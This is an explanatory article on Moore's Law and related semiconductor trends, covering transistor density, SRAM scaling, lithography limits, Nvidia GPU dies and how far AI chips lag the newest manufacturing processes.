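# Moore's Law, Related Hardware Trends and the Compute Available to Machine Learning

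## What does Moore's Law say, and what is it confused with?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a physical chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chipmaker, and co-founded Intel in 1968. Moore published a first version of the forecast in 1965 and revised it in 1975. Intel's *Press Kit* adds the condition that the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost".

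Moore's Law matters to machine learning because any forecast of the computing available to AI developers depends partly on how fast chips improve. Forecasters who use the phrase "doubling every two years" need to know which quantity is doubling, because over sixty years people have attached Moore's name to at least five, and these no longer change at similar rates.

### How a chip is made

A transistor is an electrical switch in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Transistors wired together can add, compare and store numbers. Manufacturers build billions of them on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon, using lithography, which prints the circuit pattern with light. They then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies, each carrying one circuit. "Chip" loosely means either the bare die or the finished package around it. Some dies have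 defects and do not work, and the share that do work is called the yield.

A manufacturer pays mainly for the area of silicon it processes, and much less for the number of transistors it prints there. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) compared the business to selling real estate and said the price had stayed near a billion dollars an acre throughout his time in the industry. If that price holds steady, halving the area of a transistor halves its cost.

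### What Moore predicted

In 1965 an integrated circuit, with all its components on one piece of silicon, cost more than the same circuit wired from separate parts, and the main customer was the military. Sceptics wrongly calculated that integrated circuits would almost never work. Only 10 to 20 percent of transistors worked, so they reasoned that a circuit of eight, each with a one-in-five chance, would work about once in 390,000 attempts. The lithography specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that the chances do not multiply, because defects are spots on the wafer and a spot that ruins one transistor tends to ruin its neighbour too.

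Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, answered the sceptics by showing how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a die. The cost is high when there are only a few, because they split the cost of the silicon and the package between them. Adding components lowers it until there are so many that falling yield raises it again. Moore put the minimum at about 50 components in 1965. That number had doubled roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975.

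Moore's original claim concerned the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, not the largest number that could be manufactured. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, reasoned that the two numbers would be close because costs rise so steeply past the minimum. "Components" included resistors, diodes and capacitors as well as transistors. The forecast was based on only five data points, the earliest a single transistor from 1959 and the latest a chip still in Fairchild's laboratory. Even so, by 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, within a factor of two of the forecast.

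In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed the growth in components per chip to three factors. The count had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger dies accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning mostly the removal of wasted space between components. Intel's newest memory design, the charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its elements side by side, so Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without further gains from cleverness, he wrote, growth might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

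The two-year doubling period is a rounded figure. The 65,000-fold rise in components per chip amounts to 16 doublings in 16 years. Larger dies and finer lines accounted for a 640-fold rise, or a little over nine doublings, so they alone would have doubled the count about every 1.7 years. Moore later admitted that, for simplicity, he had rounded up to half the share of growth he attributed to cleverness, and in 1995 he found that the unrounded slope fitted the following two decades better. He also expected the slowdown too late. He thought CCD memories would sustain the yearly doubling for another five years, but stray radiation corrupted their data, Intel abandoned them, and the slowdown came at once.

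The trend also describes the frontier, not the average chip. In a historical study of the law, Mollick (2006) points out that Moore's 1975 graph includes no chips from 1965 to 1968, because Moore thought no product of those years came near the potential limit. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 with a label that dropped Moore's restriction to "complex" circuits. Mollick suspects the public belief in an unbroken, universal law started with these reprints, though he concedes the evidence is circumstantial.

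### A target, and the nodes that mark it

The two-year pace of Moore's Law depends on what firms spend and what customers will buy. Physics limits how small a transistor can get, but no physical law sets how fast the industry approaches that limit. Moore wrote in 2006 that "Moore's law is really about economics". A firm that falls behind gets fewer transistors out of the same expensive silicon and has slower products to sell, so it has a strong reason to keep up. By his account, the industry did not analyse its pace at first. Then firms noticed the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it, and the Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap with a new generation of manufacturing every three years. Once everyone knew the schedule, companies began to bring out a generation every two years to get ahead of one another.

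That last episode is good evidence that the law worked as a target, since a natural regularity would not speed up because people had noticed it. Moore was not a neutral source, as he was describing his own industry and his own fame, but Mollick also treats the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick attributes its steadiness after the late 1970s to standardised products and foreign competition. A target can lapse when meeting it is no longer profitable, and as early as 1995 Moore worried that factory costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue.

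The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a process node and labels it with a length, such as "5 nm" (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). According to WikiChip's *Technology Node*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of chips, the label roughly matched the length of the transistor's gate until the late 1990s. Intel's 0.5-micrometre process, for example, had gates 0.5 micrometres long. But at the 45 nm node Intel's gates measured 25 nm, and after the 32 nm node they got longer while the rest of the transistor shrank.

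Manufacturers kept multiplying the node name by 0.7 on schedule anyway. To double density, a new node must shrink the spacing of gates and of wires to about 0.7 of its old value in each direction, because 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly one half. For the node called "5 nm", the industry roadmap quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* gives a distance of 48 nm from one gate to the next and 36 nm from one wire to the next. Node names also don't compare well across companies. For example, WikiChip equates Intel's 10 nm with its competitors' 7 nm.

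### Processors, operations and number formats

A processor is a chip that carries out calculations. The general-purpose kind, the CPU, runs the varied software of phones, laptops and servers, and its designers devote much of the chip to running a few streams of instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simpler arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers built GPUs to draw images, which means doing the same calculation for millions of pixels, and training a neural network needs much the same kind of work. Nvidia now designs its datacentre GPUs largely for that purpose. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom AI chips that were not developed from graphics processors. The term "AI chip" covers both the datacentre GPUs and the custom designs.

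The usual measure of an AI chip's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures its rate, like distance and speed. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one day, or 86,400 seconds, performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chipmakers quote peak rates, but real workloads reach only part of the peak.

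A rate in FLOP/s means little without its number format, the number of bits used to represent each number. Thirty-two bits (FP32) can represent about four billion different values, sixteen bits (FP16) 65,536, eight bits (FP8) 256 and four bits (FP4) only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a rough rule that halving the bits doubles a chip's throughput. Neural networks work surprisingly well with coarse numbers. According to Nvidia, its H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation released in 2022, switches between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations from one layer of a network to the next. A maker can therefore quote a much higher figure for a new chip than for its predecessor simply by giving the rate in a shorter format.

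### Five claims under one name

By 1995 Moore could remark that his law had come to refer to almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper, the graph paper on which steady percentage growth looks straight. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, traces the spread of the name from the cost of manufacturing chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Five versions matter for AI compute:

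- Transistors per chip, which is Moore's Law as defined above.
- Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon.
- Cost per transistor.
- Processor speed, in instructions or FLOP per second.
- Computing per dollar, or price-performance: speed divided by the purchase price.

A larger die raises the number of transistors per chip but doesn't change their density. Cost per transistor falls only while density grows faster than the price of silicon area. According to IEEE Spectrum, that price rose about 10% a year in the decade to 2015, while the area of a transistor fell 25% a year, so each transistor still became about 17% cheaper per year. Mack warned that cost per transistor might soon stop falling.

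Speed is the least closely tied to transistor count. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which went from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with no change in the number of transistors. People confused the two because, until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used proportionally less power, a rule known as Dennard scaling. The popular "doubling every 18 months" comes from this confusion. Moore protested, "I never said 18 months". The Chip Letter quotes his explanation that his Intel colleague David House combined the two-year doubling with faster transistors and concluded that computer performance would double every 18 months.

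Computing per dollar depends on all of this and also on chip design, number formats and the seller's margin, so it can't be calculated from transistor counts alone. The price of Nvidia's flagship AI chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

Two generations of Nvidia GPUs show how transistors per chip can keep pace while density lags. The transistor counts and areas below are Nvidia's own, from a conference presentation by Tirumala and Wong (2024). The densities and ratios are calculated from those figures.

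| | Hopper (2022) | Blackwell (2024) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | over 80 billion | over 208 billion | about 2.6 |
| Silicon area | 814 mm² | over 1,600 mm² | about 2 |
| Transistors per mm² | about 98 million | about 130 million | about 1.3 |

In two years the number of transistors more than doubled, as Moore's Law requires, while density rose by only a third. The middle row shows why. A Blackwell GPU consists of two dies of 104 billion transistors each, joined in one package and made with a refined version of the Hopper process, according to The Next Platform. Each die is already about as large as lithography can print. The number of transistors per die also rose by a factor of only 1.3, so whether even the strict form of the law holds here depends on what counts as a chip. Moore's 1965 article had already suggested that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller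 units, packaged separately and then connected.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some authors state these trends as a percentage per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

For growth of 41% a year, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 1.41 is 0.344, so the doubling time is 2.0 years: this is Moore's Law as a percentage. For 36% the divisor is 0.307 and the answer 2.3 years. For 10% it is 0.0953, which gives 7.3 years. To go the other way, g = 2^(1/T) − 1. Small differences in the rate add up over a decade:

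| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Moore, 1965) | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| 59% (House) | 1.5 years | about 100-fold |
| 41% (Moore, 1975) | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| 36% | 2.3 years | 22-fold |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold |

Published growth rates do not always match the doubling times given with them. Mollick fitted a curve to the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and reported growth of 31% a year, or a doubling about every 26 months. At 31% compounded yearly, density takes 31 months to double. The two figures roughly match only if 31% is a continuous rate, the exponent in the fitted curve. The discrepancy is wider in Epoch AI's overview, which reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by roughly 40% each year and doubles about every 2.7 years. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in 2.1 years,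 and doubling in 2.7 years requires growth of 29% a year. Over ten years, 40% annual growth gives a 29-fold gain, while doubling every 2.7 years gives a 13-fold gain.

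## Are transistors still shrinking?

Chipmakers still fit more transistors into each square millimetre, but progress is slower than before 2020, and little of the gain now comes from smaller parts. Until 2020, the density of logic, the circuitry that calculates, doubled in slightly less than two and a half years; since then, doubling has taken roughly five to seven years. The cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor, have barely shrunk since 2020.

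### What engineers measure instead of the node name

Node names stopped matching gate length partly because gates shorter than those in Intel's 45 nm process would have made worse transistors, according to WikiChip. Density kept rising because a transistor is much larger than its gate, and engineers could still shrink the rest.

Chip processes are now compared by distances that a laboratory can measure on a finished chip. Gate pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring gates. Metal pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires, measured where the wires are finest, and half of it, the half-pitch, is roughly the width of one wire. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks that each do one simple operation. As *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* explains, gate pitch largely determines the width of such a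 cell, so comparing processes also requires a figure for cell height. For on-chip memory, the usual measure is the area of a single SRAM cell.

Intel's way of turning these distances into transistors per square millimetre is to average two common cells. According to WikiChip, the formula gives 60% of the weight to a NAND gate, one of the smallest logic blocks, and 40% to a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* assumes a NAND gate with four transistors in a width of three gate pitches, and a flip-flop with 32 transistors in nineteen. For gate pitch g and cell height h, the density is then

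D = 0.6 × 4/(3gh) + 0.4 × 32/(19gh) ≈ 1.47/(gh).

Intel's 10 nm process has a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 272 nm, which gives 100.3 million transistors per square millimetre. This supports Intel's 2017 claim of 100.8 million, reported in Design & Reuse's *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes*.

Real chips deviate from the formula. It leaves out analogue circuits and SRAM, which is denser than logic, and ignores the space that designers leave around hot spots. A tighter metal pitch also doesn't guarantee a denser chip. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, measured a metal pitch of 32.5 nm on a Huawei phone processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor, built on the 18A process, has a looser pitch of 36 nm. Yet SMIC's process is 38% behind 18A in density, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*.

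### Logic density since 2010

The table tracks the most advanced chipmaking processes, mostly those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs. It covers only logic, and the last column distinguishes manufacturers' claims from outside calculations.

| Process | Volume production | Million logic transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 28 nm | about 2010 | about 7 | Extrapolated back from N16 |
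| TSMC N16 | 2015 | 29 | Derived from WikiChip Fuse's example chip |
| Intel 10 nm | announced 2017 | 101 | Intel's claim, matched by calculation |
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 91 | Angstronomics' calculation from cell dimensions |
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 138 | WikiChip's listing |
| TSMC N3 | 2023 | 191 | Derived from WikiChip Fuse's provisional values |
| TSMC N3E | 2023 | 221 | TSMC's claimed 1.6-fold gain over N5 |
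| 2 nm class | end of 2025 | about 313 | TechInsights' estimate |

The N16 and N3 figures come from a worked example in WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), a report from the industry's main conference on transistors. The example follows a hypothetical chip of ten billion transistors, 60% of them logic, from one process to the next. Dividing the six billion logic transistors by the area they occupy gives the densities above. The 2010 figure is based on the 25% annual fall in transistor area that IEEE Spectrum gave for the decade to 2015.

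At that rate, density doubles every 2.4 years. From N16 in 2015 to N5 in 2020, density rose 4.8-fold, doubling every 2.2 years. So growth in logic density did not slow before 2020, at least at TSMC.

Estimates of how fast transistor density has grown since 2020 vary by source. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* reports an estimate of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, by TechInsights, a firm that reverse-engineers chips. That implies a doubling every 4.7 years since N5. TSMC itself claims an increase of 1.6 times from N5 to N3E and up to 1.2 times from N3E to N2, a combined factor of 1.9 in about five and a half years, or a doubling every 5.9 years. Replacing the 1.6 with WikiChip Fuse's lower estimate for N3 gives a doubling time of 7.5 years.

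The TechInsights figure probably assumes a different mix of cells, since TSMC's claimed gains would bring N5's 138 million to only 265 million. The figure is also partly TSMC's own claim, because Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, explains that TechInsights measured N3E's pitches itself but relied on TSMC's announced improvement for N2. TSMC's conference paper on N2 gave no pitches or SRAM cell size, and Jones calls it marketing. He still ranks TSMC's logic well ahead of Intel's in density, with Samsung third.

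Density appears to have grown more slowly in shipped chips than in these logic figures. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, an essay that revisits forecasts its author made in 2021, the densest chips on the market in late 2025 were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020. At that rate, density takes more than a decade to double. The comparison exaggerates the slowdown because the M1 was unusually dense for its time, and it excludes N2 chips, which were not yet on sale. TSMC began volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. But most of the gap between the 35% and TSMC's claimed 60% arises because logic fills only part of a chip.

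### The stall in on-chip memory

An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of four transistors. Two more transistors connect the loop to the bitline, the wire that carries the bit in and out. TSMC's smallest cell measured 0.027 square micrometres at N7 and 0.021 at N5. In December 2022 the company revealed that the cell in N3E, a version of its 3 nm process, would also measure 0.021. The original version, N3B, had a cell of 0.0199, only 5% smaller than N5's, and WikiChip Fuse did not expect many products to use N3B.

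The densest SRAM cells in Intel's and TSMC's newest processes, 18A and N2, both measure 0.021 square micrometres, according to *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025). TSMC was already producing cells of that size in 2020.

Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, published before TSMC presented N2 in December 2024, gave a conflicting cell size of 0.0175 square micrometres. The larger value is more credible because LaPedus took it from TSMC's later paper on the memory design itself, and that paper explains how density could rise without a smaller cell.

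N2 stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 32 for N5 according to Lammers, who covered the N2 presentation for Semiconductor Digest. That is a 19% gain in five years. TSMC claims a 10% gain over its previous process. The improvement comes from the circuits around the cells, which amplify signals and select rows. The new transistors leak less when switched off, so TSMC could attach 512 cells to each bitline, up from a maximum of 256, and more cells now share those circuits.

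Memory cells filled about 70% of the area of a memory array at N5 and fill about 84% at N2 (cell area times bits per square millimetre, with a megabit as 2²⁰ bits). Eliminating the remaining overhead would increase density by only another 19%, and any gain beyond that would require smaller cells.

The memory cell is hard to shrink because its bit must stay unchanged during a read but be changeable during a write. Intel's designers describe this trade-off in terms of two transistors, the one that connects the cell to the bitline and the one that pulls the stored voltage down. Making the connecting transistor weaker makes reads safer but writes harder. Designers balance the two by choosing each transistor's width, but in the fin transistors of N5 and N3, width comes only in whole fins. The densest memory cells already had one fin per transistor, while logic cells still had fins that could be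 removed. Small transistors also differ more from one another, and a large memory contains so many cells that even rare outliers cause failures.

WikiChip Fuse's example chip measures 255 mm² on N16, and SRAM occupies 17.6% of it. On N5 the chip shrinks to 56 mm² and the SRAM share grows to 22.5%. On N3 it shrinks only to 44 mm², and SRAM takes up nearly 30%. If N2 then increases density by the 15% that TSMC claims for a design with mixed contents, the whole chip will be 1.46 times as dense as on N5, which is equivalent to a doubling every ten years.

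The penalty grows with the amount of memory. If SRAM fills a share s of a chip and does not shrink while logic becomes 1.6 times denser, the whole chip gains a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/1.6).

The gain is 43% when SRAM covers 20% of the chip, 23% when it covers half, and only 8% when it covers 80%. WikiChip Fuse therefore expected AI start-ups whose designs cover most of the chip with SRAM to run into trouble first. A company can also make its memory on an older process. AMD bonds extra cache (memory for data the processor is about to need) on top of some of its processors. Samavedam of imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with manufacturers, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Tech forecast fab processes to watch through 2040* that large caches no longer make sense on the most advanced node.

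### What supplies density now

Intel has increased density in its recent processes without finer spacing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists a gate pitch of 50 nm for the Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A processes. The metal pitch grew slightly in 18A, from 30 nm to 32 nm. But 18A's high-performance cells are 180 nm tall instead of 240 nm, so a cell with the same number of gates needs a quarter less area. Cells have become shorter because engineers changed the transistor's shape, the cell layout and the route by which power reaches the cell.

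In older, flat transistors, current ran through a channel under the gate. Starting at 22 nm, Intel made the channel a thin upright fin and wrapped the gate over its top and both sides. Current flows along all three surfaces, so the channel's effective width is twice the fin's height plus its thickness. A taller fin therefore carries more current without taking up more area. A cell can then do the same job with fewer fins, and each fin removed makes the cell shorter.

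**Joint design of process and circuits.** In design-technology co-optimisation, the people who develop the process and those who draw the cells decide together which spaces they can remove. For example, N7 needed an extra gate pitch of isolation for each cell that later processes don't need. In the density formula, removing it raises N7 from 91 to 108 million transistors per square millimetre, a gain of 19% with every pitch unchanged. At 3 nm TSMC added FinFlex, which lets designers mix cells with more and fewer fins in one block. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, describes it as partly making up for the density that N3E lost when TSMC simplified the manufacturing to save money. N3 had reduced the gate pitch by 6 nm from N5's 51 nm, a cut of 12%, whereas a traditional generation would have cut it by 30%.

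In a **gate-all-around transistor**, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This controls the current better than a gate on three sides of a fin, so less leaks through when the transistor is off. Designers can also choose any sheet width, whereas they could widen a fin-based transistor only by adding whole fins. Samsung shipped the first gate-all-around chips in 2022, and TSMC adopted the design for its N2 process. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) found four stacked sheets in the transistors of a shipped Intel 18A processor. The change improves power and speed more than density. TSMC claims 25–30% lower power for N2, but only 15% more transistors per square millimetre in a mixed design.

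Chips used to carry signals and power through the same layers of wiring above the transistors. Intel's 18A process uses backside power delivery, which brings power in from the back of the wafer and frees room on the front. Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* reports that cells covered more than 90% of the available area in parts of a test chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* cites voltage losses up to 30% lower and 5–10% higher cell density in on-chip memories, along with harder cooling. Intel's engineers, however, found that putting the power connections inside an SRAM cell makes it considerably larger. TSMC left backside power out of N2, and Jones expected it to arrive with the A16 process in 2026 or 2027.

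A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) places one of the two complementary kinds of transistor used in logic on top of the other, whereas today they sit side by side. Intel built such pairs in 2023 at a gate pitch of 60 nm, and TSMC has built an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, at 48 nm, according to Semiconductor Digest. These are laboratory devices. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that imec expects production in 2033, with a gate pitch of 42 nm and cells about 80 nm tall. An earlier roadmap on SemiWiki showed stacked transistors arriving around 2029.

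### Lithography and the reticle limit

Wires and gates can only be as fine as the pattern that lithography prints. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The finest half-pitch they can resolve is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Today's machines have an NA of 0.33 and can in principle resolve a half-pitch of 12 nm. Manufacturers print finer patterns by splitting them over several exposures or extra processing steps. High-NA machines, with an NA of 0.55, should resolve 12 × 0.33/0.55, or about 7 nm, in a single exposure.

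The industry's common forecast is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published by the engineers' association IEEE. *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Lithography* (2022) projects that the minimum half-pitch will fall from 12 nm in 2022 to 10 nm in 2025 and 8 nm in 2028. It then stays at 8 nm until 2037, while the node label drops from "1.5 nm" to "0.5 nm". The forecast includes several tiers of stacked transistors from 2031 on.

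*The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that a newer edition of the roadmap moves 8 nm from 2028 to 2033, with 7 nm to follow. The essay relied on AI tools to scan the documents, so the new date has weaker support than the old one. It quotes the roadmap's explanation that finer pitches have become less urgent because of better joint design and advanced packaging, which joins several dies closely enough to work as one chip. The five-year delay could therefore mean that manufacturers can't print finer wires at a reasonable price, or that they have found cheaper ways to get the same density.

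High-NA lithography has also been delayed. In 2022 IEEE expected chipmakers to have the machines in 2024 and perhaps to print 10 nm half-pitches with them in 2025. The Dutch manufacturer ASML did deliver machines, and SPIE's *Chip manufacturers discuss advanced lithography challenges and solutions* describes an Intel executive showing the first light from a production tool. But the 2 nm processes now in production were designed around the older machines. Imec's 2026 roadmap introduces high NA at the A14 ("1.4 nm") generation, which matches Intel's plans, but TSMC does not plan to use it even for that generation.

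Part of the difficulty is randomness. A pattern forms when photons trigger reactions in a light-sensitive film, and a smaller feature receives fewer photons, so random variation in their number matters more. IEEE expected dimensions to shrink by about 20% per node, which leaves 64% of the area, so exposure must increase by roughly 50% to keep the number of reactions per feature constant. High-NA optics also have a shallow depth of focus, so they need thinner films, which absorb less light.

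High-NA optics also make large chips harder to produce, because they halve the area a lithography machine can expose at once. Current machines project the pattern from a mask, or reticle, onto a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², which is known as the reticle limit. A single die can't easily be larger, and the largest ones measure a little over 800 mm². Current machines shrink the mask's pattern fourfold in both directions, but High-NA optics have to shrink it eightfold in one of them, so the same mask fills a field of only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

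Nvidia's H100 die, at 814 mm², would not fit in half an exposure field. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) discusses three ways around this. Manufacturers could stitch two exposures together, switch to larger masks, or build products from smaller dies in one package. Stitching requires very precise alignment, and larger masks would require new equipment for mask makers.

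### Density and silicon area in Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia's datacentre GPU dies have been close to the reticle limit for years, so they are a good test of how much density alone contributes. The table adds the A100 of 2020 to the comparison of Hopper (the H100) with Blackwell (the B200). The transistor counts and die areas again come from Nvidia.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
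| Transistors | 54.2 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| Silicon area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| Million transistors per mm² | 66 | 98 | 130 |

The number of transistors is density times area. From the A100 to the H100, the count rose by a factor of 1.48 on slightly less silicon, so the whole increase came from density. From the H100 to the B200, the count rose by a factor of 2.6. Area grew by a factor of 1.97 and density by a factor of 1.32, so on a logarithmic scale about 70% of the increase came from using two dies instead of one.

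Over all four years the number of transistors grew 3.8-fold, doubling every 2.1 years, which matches Moore's Law almost exactly. But density only doubled, and the rest of the growth came from using twice as much silicon. The A100's die was already at the size limit, so Nvidia had to join two dies in one package. This also improves performance in ways that have little to do with transistor size.

These figures cover everything on the chip, so they are lower than those in the logic table. The H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, while the logic formula gives 138 million for its N5-family process. Design also affects density, since the B200 gained its 32% without moving to a new node.

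### Has scaling hit a wall?

Many of the dimensions that used to define scaling have stopped shrinking or soon will. The smallest SRAM cell is no smaller than it was in 2020. Intel's gate pitch has stayed the same for three processes, and imec projects that gate pitch will still be 42 nm in 2033. New processes also arrive less often. Gwennap noted in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* that TSMC's 3 nm chips would ship three years after its 5 nm chips, rather than two, and with a smaller gain. Hutcheson argues in *Moore's Law broken?* that the slower growth in density is enough to raise the cost per transistor, and concludes that the classic version of the law is broken.

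The opposing view is that smaller dimensions mattered only as a way to increase density, which is still rising. Logic density has roughly doubled since N5, according to TSMC's own claims. Even Hutcheson observes that designers keep moving to new processes despite the cost, so they must be getting some benefit. Predictions of the end also have a poor record, because engineers repeatedly put off the hard version of a shrink and found an easier substitute. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* leaves open whether the delayed roadmap reflects a plateau or more such substitutes, but concludes that the evidence favours the pessimists. Its author, who had been optimistic in 2021, regrets having missed how much the SRAM stall would matter.

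The pessimists are right about dimensions, and nearly right about density for chips that are mostly memory. For logic, the view that density is still growing, but more slowly, fits the data better. That growth may be hard to sustain because several recent gains can't be repeated, such as removing gaps between cells and moving the power wires to the back of the chip to free space on the front. Manufacturers could in principle keep stacking more tiers, but each tier needs more critical exposures, and each exposure can introduce a fatal defect. IEEE calculated in 2023 that stacking would require cutting defects per exposure about tenfold with each node, many times faster than the industry manages now.

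Under SemiWiki's roadmap, transistor density grows more slowly than it used to, even if stacking succeeds. The roadmap projects about 757 million logic transistors per square millimetre by 2034. TechInsights estimates 313 million for today's 2 nm class, so density would double about every seven years.

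## Do AI chips use the newest transistors?

Most AI chips use transistors that phones or laptops had two to three years earlier. Datacentre GPUs have been about two years behind the most advanced processors from any company since 2010, and three years behind at 3 nm. The gap could close at 2 nm, because AI companies now compete with Apple for the same factories.

### The lag at each node

Because node names don't match across companies, the table groups 32 nm with 28 nm and 16 nm with 14 nm. It lists the year each product first shipped or its owner first deployed it. The lags are differences between calendar years, so they can be wrong by several months.

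| Node | First CPU or phone chip | First large datacentre GPU | GPU lag (years) | Early custom AI chip | Custom lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 28 nm | Intel Westmere, 2010 | Nvidia K20, 2012 | 2 | Google TPU v1, 2015 | 5 |
| 16 and 14 nm | Intel Core M, 2014 | Nvidia P100, 2016 | 2 | Google TPU v2, 2017 | 3 |
| 7 nm | Apple A12, 2018 | Nvidia A100, 2020 | 2 | Huawei Ascend 910, 2019 | 1 |
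| 5 nm | Apple A14, 2020 | Nvidia H100, 2022 | 2 | Microsoft Maia 100, 2024 | 4 |
| 3 nm | Apple A17 Pro, 2023 | Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | 3 | Amazon Trainium3, 2025 | 2 |
| 2 nm class | Intel Panther Lake, 2026 | AMD MI455X, announced for 2026 | 0 if on time | – | – |

The process nodes of custom chips are less certain than those of GPUs, because the chips' owners often keep them secret. *New Chips for Machine Intelligence* (2019), a blog's comparison of early designs, lists TPU v1 at 28 nm and gives 20 nm as a guess for TPU v2. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), written by Google engineers, gives 16 nm for TPU v2. TPU v1 was slow to adopt its node, and the lag for later custom chips shows no steady trend.

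How far GPUs lag depends on which chips they are compared with. Intel owned the most advanced factories until the mid-2010s and made almost only its own chips there, so Nvidia could not have matched Intel's schedule with any design. Phone chips made by TSMC, which also made Nvidia's GPUs, are a fairer comparison for that period. Qualcomm's first 28 nm phone chips came out in 2012, the same year as the K20, and Apple's first 16 nm chip came out in 2015, a year before the P100. The lag behind phone chips then grew to two years for the next two GPUs in the comparison and three years for the last.

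These lags are also minimums, because a GPU stays on sale for years after its launch. Nvidia skipped the 20 nm and 10 nm nodes in its datacentre GPUs, and its best datacentre GPUs still used 28 nm transistors until the P100 arrived in 2016.

### Early capacity and defects

A new process starts with few machines running, and TSMC sells much of the early output in advance, usually to Apple. Apple needs tens of millions of chips for each autumn's phones, and the chips are small, at roughly 100 mm². Apple reportedly secured more than half of the initial 2 nm capacity (Lefebvre, 2026, *TSMC démarre la production de masse des puces 2nm*).

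Small chips also suit a young process because defects ruin fewer of them. Suppose defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then has A·D defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

Y = exp(−A·D).

The table applies this to a die the size of a phone chip, at 100 mm² (1 cm²), and one the size of a GPU, at 800 mm² (8 cm²). The defect densities are illustrative. The higher one represents a young process and the lower one a mature process.

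| Defects per cm² | Yield, 100 mm² | Yield, 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | exp(−0.3) = 74% | exp(−2.4) = 9% |
| 0.1 | exp(−0.1) = 90% | exp(−0.8) = 45% |

About 60 of the large dies fit on a standard wafer, so a wafer gives five working GPUs on the young process and 27 on the mature one. Waiting for the process to mature gives a phone maker 22% more working chips per wafer and a GPU maker about five times as many.

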